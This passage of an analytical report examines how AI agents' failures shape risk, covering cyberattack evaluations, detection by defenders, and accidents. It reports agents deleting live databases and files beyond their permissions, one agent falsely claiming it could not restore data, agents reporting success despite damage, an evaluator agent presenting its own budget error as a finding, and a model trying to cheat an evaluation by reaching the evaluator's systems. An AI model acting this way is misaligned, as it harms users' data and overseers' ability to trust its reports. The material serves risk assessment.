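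Some of the wins and losses are less clear than they appear in the table. The study counted one business run as a win for the attacker, although the attacker had captured only two machines and the study's definition required either three machines or control of the whole network. The time limit may partly explain the military results. The attackers had about five and a half hours, whereas an unopposed attacker had needed about 48 hours in total to take over the military range and about four to take over the business range. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would have made no difference because the attackers had run out of routes and were repeating themselves. That is plausible, but someone misusing an agent could come back the next day with a new idea.

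Both studies come largely from Alias Robotics, which developed the smaller defending model. All the attackers in the second study used the same model and software set-up. Independent results would help, especially with a human security team.

In a third test, defenders ended attacks more often. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) tested AI defenders that could act only through a fixed menu of responses. It ran 18 trials in a small simulated company, against an attack modelled on DarkSide, a criminal ransomware group. The defender blocked the right connection and contained the attack in 13 trials (72%), though with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 90%. In four others, the system rejected the defender's report for not fitting the required format, and in one the defender decided to do nothing, so defending agents evidently have reliability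 problems too.

None of these studies reports d itself. An assessor can estimate it by multiplying the chance that someone notices a failed attempt by the chance that the response then shuts the misuser out. If defenders notice 70% of failures but their response works only 20% of the time, d is 14%, and an agent with p = 0.3 eventually succeeds 75% of the time. If every response worked, d would be 70% and the agent would eventually succeed 38% of the time. On the business range, the response was the weaker of the two steps.

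To measure d properly, the evaluator has to stop resetting the range between attempts. The same defender should stay in place and keep what it has learned, and the evaluator should record after each failure whether another attempt could begin.

### Whether errors give an agent away

Errors seem to make agents easier to detect if the target has good monitoring. In the 20 runs by Balassone and colleagues, wide searches of the network and long series of failed logins usually triggered detection. None of the agents took the usual precautions against discovery, such as disguising their traffic or removing traces, although some were imitating groups known for stealth. The fully automated attack that Google reported also left noisy traces.

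A test of a real system's defences had more mixed results. For AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, staff ran several models against a copy of the institute's own research platform, with the same defences as the original. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150. A basic commercial alerting tool flagged none of the agents' activity, but a more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. Whether the same errors raised an alarm would therefore depend on which tool an organisation used. Even a very large number of errors can go undetected. In one of the military runs, the attacker made more than 80,000 failed password guesses and the defending agent never noticed.

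An agent that lacks an ability it needs may be especially easy to detect, because it keeps trying things that cannot work. AISI accidentally set an impossible task in one of its cyber evaluations. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. By contrast, a random slip, such as forgetting an earlier finding, may leave no trace visible to others. If this holds generally, systematic deficits protect people both by making the attempt fail and by drawing attention to it.

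Detection can also come late. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in which agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. The security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 and contained the incident within about an hour. But the runs had begun on 25 July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, so some of this activity could have gone on for up to three days before the team noticed. That delay would matter more to a misuser than how quickly the team contained the incident.

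Stealth may be improving more slowly than other skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on short, self-contained tasks. Success rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% on evading detection. If that continues, p will rise faster than d falls, and a misuser will fail less often, but each failure will be almost as risky for them as before. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

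The 52% needs to be read with care because it is an average over a small set of evasion tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once and always succeeded in the other two categories, so the two tasks it never solved must have been about evasion. With most skills, a misuser could make up for unreliability by trying again, but a failed attempt at evasion exposes the misuser, so the success rate on a single attempt is what matters. An attack that needed three independent acts of evasion, each with a 52% chance of success, would stay hidden 14% of the time.

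Evaluators may also be underestimating how stealthy agents can be. Balassone and colleagues have not yet tested instructions that focus on stealth or tools made for it, so the agents' noisiness could be partly due to inadequate elicitation.

### When retries need materials and time

An agent at a computer can start again within minutes. If a pathway includes physical work, each attempt may take weeks, consume materials that are hard to replace, and expose people to injury or to the suspicion of neighbours and suppliers. The number of attempts then has a limit, k, and the chance of success becomes

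S × [1 − ((1 − p)(1 − d))^k]

Suppose each attempt takes six weeks and has a 10% chance of success. The group can then make about eight attempts in a year. If no failure is terminal, it has a 57% chance of succeeding within the year. If one failure in five is terminal, the chance is 33%.

A higher success rate matters more with so few attempts. When retries are unlimited and safe, doubling p halves the expected number of attempts but doesn't change the final outcome. Here, doubling p from 10% to 20% raises the chance of success within the year from 33% to 54%. An assessor of a physical pathway should therefore check carefully whether AI raises the success rate of each attempt, even slightly, as it may have done for cell culture in the laboratory trial with novices.

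The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo shows that a determined group can fail for years and keep trying. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman, Leighton and colleagues (2011) reconstructed its weapons programmes, partly from interviews with imprisoned members. The group began trying to use biological weapons in 1990 and released material several times over the next few years, but nobody is known to have died as a result. It also turned to chemical weapons, and in late 1993 it tried twice to kill the leader of a rival religious movement. The second attempt badly injured one of its own members instead.

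None of these failures ended the attempt. In 1993, neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the group's buildings in Tokyo, but officials did not recognise it as an attack. In June 1994, the group released a nerve agent in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. The police first suspected a local resident whose wife was among the victims. In March 1995, the group attacked the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

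The failures still slowed the group, which had trained scientists but took about four years to kill anyone in a chemical or biological attack. By the end of 1994, investigators had found chemical traces near its main site, and a newspaper reported this on New Year's Day. The group then destroyed much of its stock, so it had to prepare the subway attack in a hurry and with less material. This probably saved many lives. But the threat of discovery also brought the attack forward, because the group expected police raids. Police raided the group two days after the attack and ended the programme. Japan executed the leader, Shoko Asahara, and 12 other members in 2018.

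Aum survived at least five failed attacks before Matsumoto. If each had carried a 50% risk of ending the programme, its chance of surviving all five would have been about 3%, so the real risk was probably much lower. The case is not typical, though, because groups that the police stop after their first failure rarely become famous. Aum also had money, a large membership and the legal protection of a religious organisation, which made the police cautious. Danzig and colleagues compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, where most chambers are harmless but some are loaded.

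### What each side learns from a failure

The formula for eventual success applies the same probabilities to every attempt, but the misuser can learn from failures. Suppose p starts at 5% and one failure in five is terminal. Without learning, the misuser eventually succeeds 21% of the time. If p doubles after each failure until it reaches 40%, this rises to 50%.

Defenders also learn from failed attempts. If d also doubles after each failure, from 20% to 40% and 80%, and every later failure is terminal, the misuser's chance drops back to 23%. The numbers are invented, but they show why an assessor has to count learning on both sides: a target that improves at the same pace offsets some of the misuser's improvement.

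Attackers and defenders can both improve quickly. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite work in which adversaries raised an agent's capability by more than 40% within a fixed computing budget. AISI repaired the flaws that the models found in its platform, so the five-step route would fail today however often someone tried it. Some repairs protect many targets at once. Irregular is reporting the previously unknown flaws that GPT-6 Astra found in widely used software to the parties who can fix them. Once customers install a fix, a misuser who depended on that flaw can no longer use it against any of them.

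Defenders can also learn practices that harm them. In one of the business runs, the defender's own security script left behind a readable password, which the attacker found and used. In another, the defender's overly aggressive security measures caused five incidents.

Misusers have a lasting advantage because they always know when they have tried. A defender learns nothing from a failure that nobody notices or recognises, as happened with Aum's early releases. A misuser who can practise on a copy of the target also learns without risking discovery, and so has a higher p on the first real attempt. The assessor should therefore count only failures that a defender could see, since failures during practice use up only the misuser's time and computing.

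## Counting the harm that slips themselves cause

An agent's mistakes can protect people when someone is using it for an attack, but they can also hurt users who mean no harm. If an agent makes a mistake while tidying a company's files, the company may lose the files, and running the agent again won't bring them back.

### The arithmetic of rare errors

Retries work when a failed attempt leaves everything else as it was. An agent can rewrite a program that doesn't run, but it can't unsend an email. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classifies payments, deleted or overwritten data, and sent messages as irreversible.

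Retries can add to the damage, because every extra run is another chance to do something destructive. Let p be the chance that a run succeeds and q the chance that it takes a destructive action. A user who reruns the agent until it succeeds needs 1/p runs per completed task on average, and so can expect q/p destructive actions per completed task. If p is 50% and q is 1 in 1,000, that is one destructive action for every 500 completed tasks.

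The ordinary user therefore needs every run to go well, and pass^k measures the chance of that. Most failures do no lasting damage, though, so the assessor should count a run as failed here only if it does something irreversible. If each run independently has probability q of doing so, the chance that k runs include no irreversible action is (1 − q)^k, and the chance that they include at least one is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

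| Number of runs | q = 1 in 1,000 | q = 1 in 10,000 | q = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63% | 9.5% |

If 1 in 1,000 runs leads to a destructive action, 10,000 runs will produce about ten, and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000. Someone who uses the agent 100 times will probably never see one. But if 10,000 people each use it 100 times, the agent's developer can expect about 1,000.

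The table assumes that runs are independent. If the agent slips only in one unusual situation, the accidents will cluster among users whose work involves that situation. The expected total stays the same, but those users face a much higher risk than average.

Testing can't easily rule such errors out. For a 95% chance of completing 10,000 runs unharmed, a company needs an agent with q below about 1 in 195,000. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, it would need about 580,000 runs with no destructive actions. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a letter from five researchers to the US government, estimates that autonomous work in critical infrastructure will probably require 99.9% to 99.999% reliability, and states that no current agent is close to that level.

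### Three incidents

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and the deletion happened during a code freeze, when nothing in the live system should have changed. The agent then wrongly reported that it could not restore an earlier version, but Lemkin recovered the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. The deletion was reversible, but a user who believed the agent might have given up and lost the data for good.

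The instruction to freeze the code had not stopped the agent, but blocking its access to the live database would have. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

The second case, from April 2026, involved PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login problem blocked it. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported that the deletion took about nine seconds and disrupted the business for 30 hours. Three months of reservations seemed to be gone, along with the backups stored on the same volume.

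The hosting company, Railway, restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to the founder of PocketOS. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's version of events. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine that gave it control of the whole account. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent sent its command through an older programming interface that deleted volumes immediately. Either a token limited to the test environment or the same 48-hour delay, which Railway has since added, would have prevented the loss. Nobody could restore the 30 hours, though, and part of that harm fell on rental firms that had never chosen to use the agent.

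In July 2026, several users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, lost files while running it on GPT-5.6. According to Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, the model tried to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting that points to the user's home folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI found only a handful of cases, but The Decoder reported that two developers had complained of files they could not recover. In most cases, users had given the agent full access without a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, and had left off automatic review of its actions. Either protection might have prevented the deletions. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, found no reported deletion behind the sandbox or in the modes that require approval.

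OpenAI had noticed a related tendency before the release. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of the company's own coding work, in which the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, took more actions than GPT-5.5 that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI called the absolute rates low. Vaughan puts them at 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. These figures are second-hand, but if 0.019% is right, 10,000 simulated cases would contain about two serious violations.

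An assessor can't calculate q from reports like these, because nobody publishes the number of runs that went well. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. These cases show that the three incidents are not isolated, but whether 188 is high or low depends on the total number of runs.

### Small errors that became lasting damage

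The damage can start without a dramatic command. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents email accounts, persistent memory and almost unrestricted control of their own virtual machines. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner emailed it a fictional password and later asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher kept pressing, it offered to reset its whole email account and did so once the researcher confirmed. The reset wiped the email set-up on the agent's machine, which the owner had to reinstall by hand. The agent reported that it had deleted the message, but the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's server. Asking for confirmation did not prevent the harm because the agent asked the researcher,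 who wanted the deletion, rather than the owner, who would have to repair any damage.

The same agent was also given a short request to keep a timestamp in a file up to date and check it. It started two background programs with no stopping condition, which became a permanent drain on the owner's server, and then reported that the set-up was complete. An even simpler instruction, to check email and reply when appropriate, led an agent to answer the same messages repeatedly because nobody had told it how to recognise the ones it had already answered.

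Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples and did not estimate how often such errors occur. Their set-up also went against security advice from the makers of the agent software. The cases are still useful to an assessor because the agent reported success in two of them, so a count based on its reports would have missed the damage.

### Scoring harm separately from success

A success rate counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as equal failures. It can also miss harm, since an agent that completes a refund correctly but never checks the customer's identity may still count as successful. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure safety separately from success, using two scores.

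Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks none of a fixed set of rules. On the customer-service tasks in τ-bench, the rules cover unauthorised changes, correct amounts, identity checks and attempts to get around policy. Another AI model reads the full record of each task and looks for violations. Harm severity covers only the tasks with a violation. Each gets a weight for its worst violation, 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, and the score is 1 minus the average weight. The two combine as

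Safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity score)

which is 1 minus the chance of a violation times its average severity.

The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation in all the models.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave safety out because serious violations are rare and an average would hide them. Suppose an agent scores 0.8 on each of the three and does catastrophic harm in 1% of tasks. Its safety score is 0.99, so including safety would raise its average from 0.80 to about 0.85. They instead treat safety as a hard constraint, so good results elsewhere can't make up for a decline in it.

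Even the safety score can fail to distinguish frequent small harms from rare large ones. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99, so an assessor should read compliance and severity separately. The severity weights are also coarse, because a wrong refund and a destroyed company database could both count as high severity. The test is also too small to find very rare errors reliably. With five runs of each of the 26 τ-bench tasks, or 130 runs in total, an error that occurs once in 1,000 runs has only about a 12% chance of appearing.

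### Making actions reversible and what it costs

Whether an action can be undone depends largely on the system around the agent. At Railway, a deletion was permanent if made through one interface but could be reversed for 48 hours if made through another. Abdelwahab says the company's approach is to make destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

| Measure | Cost in speed | Main weakness |
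|---|---|---|
| Backups | Little during the run, but restoring takes time and recent work may be lost | Cannot recall payments or messages |
| Delayed deletion | None for the agent, though the storage stays occupied | Someone has to notice in time |
| Staged changes, which take effect only after review | Work waits for a reviewer | The reviewer may miss the mistake |
| Confirmation before costly steps | The agent waits for an answer | The wrong person may approve, or the agent may do something else |
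| Sandbox or separate test system | Someone has to move finished work to the live system | An agent that finds a login to the live system can get around it |

Backups take little time during a run, but they can fail when someone needs them. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of a finished season of a Swedish programme in October 2026. The backup system failed, so the makers had to edit the season again from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not AI, but a working backup would have saved the edit either way. Antipov's *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (2026) reports that in July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test one and destroyed its database, and that backups restored only part of the data. Backups can also expire. Replit's *Data recovery* describes a plan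 with seven days of history for live databases, so a customer who notices a mistake on the eighth day can no longer use that history to undo it.

Confirmation is practical only if it is selective. If 10,000 runs contain 50 actions each and a person needs ten seconds to approve an action, approving all of them would take about 1,400 hours. If one run in 50 includes a high-stakes step and a person spends two minutes on each of those steps, the total is under seven hours. Automatic monitoring has a similar problem. Partnership on AI warns that it can cost about as much as running the agent and can overwhelm people with alerts.

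Developers also have a reason to limit confirmations. OpenAI tests whether its models avoid work by asking for permission they don't need, so an agent that asks about everything would do badly. It separately tests whether they damage a user's data, which an agent that never asks risks doing.

An approval also has to cover the exact action. In one case from OpenAI's internal use, a user approved deleting three virtual machines. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't find them, so it ran its clean-up on three others without asking, and unsaved work on one of them may have been lost. A system that accepted the approval only for the named machines would have blocked this.

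Several imperfect measures can work well together. Ten destructive actions are expected in 10,000 runs. If a reviewer catches nine in ten, one gets through on average, and the chance that at least one gets through is still 63%. If backups then recover the data in nine in ten of the remaining cases, the chance of a permanent loss falls to about 10%. But this calculation assumes that the measures fail independently. At PocketOS, one command removed both the database and the backups that the customer could see, and only Railway's separate offsite copy saved the data.

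### Why the two effects do not cancel

A more reliable agent can cause fewer accidents but help more attacks succeed, and simply subtracting one effect from the other can mislead. Suppose a new model cuts destructive slips from 1 in 1,000 runs to 1 in 10,000, and raises the success rate at some attack from 10% to 30%. If ordinary users make a million runs and misusers make 200 attempts, accidents fall from about 1,000 to about 100, while successful attacks rise from about 20 to about 60.

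The difference of 860 fewer harmful events is a poor summary of what changed, because the 40 extra victims of attacks don't benefit from the accidents other people avoided, and one attack may do more damage than hundreds of lost files. The assessor should report accidents and misuse separately, with the number of events, their severity and who was harmed. An agent's failures should be counted as a benefit only under misuse.

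An assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol would need to count both the harm its failures prevented and the harm they caused. In OpenAI's tests, the model could not carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish against hardened targets. That limit protected the owners of such systems, but it did not help the developers whose files the model deleted.

A failed attack can also cause accidental damage. An agent that breaks into a company to copy its records may delete them by mistake. The misuser then gains nothing, but the company still loses its data. The assessor should add this damage to the misuse line even though the attempt failed.

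Counting accidents and attacks separately also makes it easier to see what would help. Narrower access and delayed deletion reduce accidents without making the agent any better at attacks. Backups can help with both, since a company can restore its data whoever deleted it.

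## Judging how long a systematic deficit will hold

A patient misuser can overcome an agent's random slips with retries and checks, so the agent's failures protect people mainly when defenders end the attempt or the agent has a systematic deficit. An assessor who relies on a deficit has to show that it is real, that the harm requires the ability the agent lacks, and that the deficit will last long enough to be useful.

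### When a deficit gives a real margin

A deficit gives a real safety margin if every route to the harm requires the missing ability, retries and larger budgets don't supply it, and the likely misusers can't supply it themselves, whether by doing the step by hand, hiring someone or using another model.

Suppose the criminal group that wants a company's customer records has an agent that never gets into a network from outside but reliably finds and copies the records once inside. If the group can buy a stolen login, it doesn't need the agent to break in. If the agent gets in when its budget rises from 2 million to 50 million tokens, the deficit lasts only until the group spends more. And if one member already knows how to break in, the group can do that step by hand. The agent's failure protects the company only if the group has none of these options.

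Assessors are rarely certain about any of the three conditions. An assessor who is 90% confident in each can be only 73% confident that all three hold, if the judgements are independent. Whether a deficit will hold also depends on the misuser, because one that stops a novice may not stop a state-sponsored group.

### How little a run of failures proves

If an agent fails all 12 of its test attempts, its success rate could still be as high as 22% per attempt, at 95% confidence. An agent with that rate would fail all 12 attempts in about one in 20 such tests. A misuser who tried ten times with it would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

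The limit for any number of failures, n, comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Failures in a row, with no success | Highest success rate still compatible | Chance of at least one success in ten tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 99% |
| 12 | 22% | 92% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
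| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% |

An assessor would need about 585 failures in a row to bring the last column below 5%. At Claude Opus's $85 a run, that would cost about $50,000 for a single task.

These are worst cases. If every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before testing, an agent that has failed 12 times has about a 7% chance of succeeding on the next attempt and a 43% chance of at least one success in the next ten. An assessor should report best estimates like these alongside the upper limit, because the limit alone makes every small test look alarming.

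The calculation also covers only one task. If each of the 12 attempts was at a different target, the agent might succeed every time against up to 22% of such targets. A misuser who would accept any target could soon find one of these.

Twelve runs that all stop at the same early step suggest that the agent lacks an ability, but bad luck looks much more likely if they end in different places, some of them one step short of the goal.

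### When poor elicitation passes for a deficit

Retrying doesn't help an agent that repeats the same set-up mistake each time, but a misuser could fix that mistake.

A clear example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, runs models through a standard harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. On the public leaderboard for one game, no leading model got beyond the first level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with a different harness. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other turned on compaction, which condenses a long history so that the model can continue. Across the benchmark, the two settings raised Sol's score to 38.3%, according to The Decoder.

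The same thing happened with a stronger model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning and used compaction. The better set-up was also cheaper, at $19,000 compared with $26,000, so a small budget would not have stopped anyone from using it. François Chollet of ARC Prize accepted such settings as fair in a test if they are general-purpose and available to every customer. Safety assessors have reason to turn on settings that every customer can use, because misusers can turn them on too.

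AI agents also make this mistake when they act as evaluators. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a case in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set the models' token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A human assessor in a hurry could easily do the same.

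Before calling a failure a deficit, the assessor should read the failed runs for signs that they hit a limit, and keep raising the budget until the success rate stops improving. It also helps to use the developer's recommended settings and to try an easier task that needs the same ability. An agent that succeeds at the easier task probably has the ability in some form.

Refusals should be judged separately from lack of ability, because a model that refuses to help with an attack fails every time, even if it could carry the attack out. The protection comes from the safeguard and ends when a misuser gets around the safeguard or finds an equally capable model without one.

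### Zero Energy

AISI's newest cyber range shows how quickly an apparent deficit can disappear between one model and the next. The range, Zero Energy, simulates the computer network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no planted attack route.

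AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. It had tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Result | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

About four months separated the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved the range, from the test of GPT-6.2 Astra, which always did. OpenAI released Sol in July, and according to Constantin, the test of GPT-6.2 Astra, which was not yet public, ran from 10 to 13 November. The median cost and time per solve each fell by more than 60% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

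Luck can't explain why GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeded and Sol never did. Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, so its true success rate is at least 78%, at 95% confidence. If Sol also had 12 attempts, its true rate was at most 22%, at the same confidence.

AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get the released model to do. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and offers a more permissive version only to security users it has approved. AISI's misconfiguration also meant that the models in effect started as an attacker who already had a foothold, though without login details. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the Astra models could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

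Both conditions also made the task easier for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its failure is stronger evidence of a deficit. However, AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. GPT-6 Astra's median solve took 42.6 hours, so an evaluator who stopped every run after 40 hours would have recorded more than half of its successes as failures.

The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems, real users or security team responding to attacks. A smaller network offers fewer ways in but is easier to search. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning the models could probably do more than this test required. It also said the results supported OpenAI's decision to place both Astra models in the highest tier of its own cyber risk scale. One criterion for that tier is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened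 target, given only a high-level goal.

An assessor who relied on Sol's deficit in July might have been right about Sol, but would have been wrong to treat the deficit as a property of AI agents in general or to assume it would last until the following summer.

### A jump within one model and a set of uneven results

A model's capabilities can jump between versions that share a name. AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates an attack on an industrial control system, and no model had solved it by April 2026. In May, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. An agent with a true success rate of 30% would fail ten times in a row only about 3% of the time. If the April version had ten attempts, it was probably less capable, though an assessor couldn't rule out bad luck. An April assessment of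 "Claude Mythos Preview" would have needed to say which version it covered.

The testing firm Irregular found more uneven progress when it compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and Irregular groups them by expected difficulty. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
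|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The Elite challenges are the best candidate here for a deficit that still holds, but they are weak grounds for predicting how long it will last. Both models score zero on them, so there is no trend to extend. The labels are also a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for a model, since Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The Elite challenges could be far beyond both models' abilities or similar to the Hard ones that Astra already solves.

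Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while AISI regards Zero Energy as a hardened target that Astra beat every time. The two organisations tested different systems and presumably defined "hardened" differently. The claim that a model "cannot attack hardened targets" is therefore too vague to support a safety margin, and the assessor should name the tasks on which the model failed.

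### Why success on a long chain jumps

A small improvement at each step can produce a large one over a whole task. The agent in the earlier 32-step example got each step right 90% of the time. Without checks, it averaged 3.2 errors per 32 steps and completed 3% of its runs. At 99% per step, it would average 0.32 errors and complete 72% of its runs.

The next table follows an agent whose error rate halves from one row to the next.

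| Error rate per step | Average steps completed before a mistake or the end | Chance of completing all 32 | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.08% | 99% |
| 10% | 9 | 3.4% | 71% |
| 5% | 15 | 19% | 12% |
| 2.5% | 22 | 44% | 0.3% |
| 1.25% | 26 | 67% | Less than 0.01% |

The improvement is steady, but an evaluator who ran ten attempts and counted only complete successes would probably count none in the first two rows. Two halvings later, the agent would finish almost half of its runs. The average number of steps completed rises much earlier, so an evaluator who tracked it would have had some warning.

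AISI's results on The Last Ones roughly fit this pattern. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 (Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*). If all the steps were equally hard, agents with those averages would finish about 46% and 22% of their runs. Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10, and an agent with a 46% success rate would finish three or fewer about a quarter of the time. Opus 4.6 finished none, which would happen about 9% of the time in ten attempts at a 22% success rate. Both models finished less often than predicted, perhaps because the later steps are harder, but luck could also explain the gap.

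### Gradual improvement or a new ability

The competing explanation is that a jump occurs when a model gains an ability its predecessors lacked. AISI's observations on Zero Energy support this view. Both Astra models treated the range as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. AISI had not seen any model do this on its ranges before.

The size of the jump is another clue. Suppose again that GPT-5.6 Sol had 12 attempts, so its success rate was at most 22% and GPT-6.2 Astra's was at least 78%. If any mistake makes a run fail, Sol's error rate was at least 1.5 mistakes per run and Astra's was at most 0.25. The gradual account therefore requires the error rate to have fallen at least sixfold, however many steps the range has.

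Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, suggests a smaller improvement between Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The average success rate rose from 27% to 59%, which corresponds to an error rate about 2.5 times lower. That leaves part of the Zero Energy jump unexplained. The rest could be due to a new ability or to a budget that was too small for Sol. The comparison is rough because it involves different Astra models and because averaging over the ten scenarios hides the differences between them.

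The two accounts can also both be right. Suppose an agent gets each of 32 steps right 90% of the time, then learns to notice nine in ten of its mistakes and redo those steps once. It would complete 54% of its runs, up from 3.4%, even though its first-try accuracy at each step had not changed. Learning to check its work is a new ability, but it improves the completion rate by leaving fewer uncorrected errors at every step.

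An assessor can tell whether the newer model improved gradually or gained an ability the older one lacked by testing the older model on each step separately, starting from a correct state. If improvement was gradual, the older model will succeed fairly often at every step. If it lacked an ability, it will do well at most steps and fail at one or two almost every time. Testing models released between the two would also help, because gradual improvement should produce some intermediate success rates.

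If an agent is improving gradually, people can use its success rates on individual steps to forecast when it will start to complete the whole chain. If the agent lacks an ability that the chain requires, they can't make that forecast from its progress on the other steps, so they should expect less warning. The deficit may last through several models or disappear with the next one.

### How soon a longer task comes within reach

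If length is the only obstacle, METR's time horizons allow a rough estimate. In Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of November 2026, time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If a task takes L hours and the current horizon is T hours, the agent will reach a 50% success rate after

months = 3.6 × log₂(L/T)

A task eight times too long needs three doublings, or about 11 months.

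A misuser who can retry doesn't have to wait that long. The next table assumes a constant hazard rate, so a task eight times as long as the horizon has a success rate of 0.5⁸.

| Months from now | Task length compared with the horizon | Success per attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 times | 0.4% | 4% |
| 3.6 | 4 times | 6% | 48% |
| 7.2 | 2 times | 25% | 94% |
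| 10.8 | Equal | 50% | 99.9% |

After less than four months, someone who can make ten attempts would have a nearly even chance of success. An assessor who waited for the horizon to reach the task's length would therefore react about seven months too late.

The estimate depends heavily on the doubling time. AISI cut its own doubling time for cyber tasks from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, gentic.news reports. A task eight times too long for current agents would be two years away at the first rate and 14 months away at the second.

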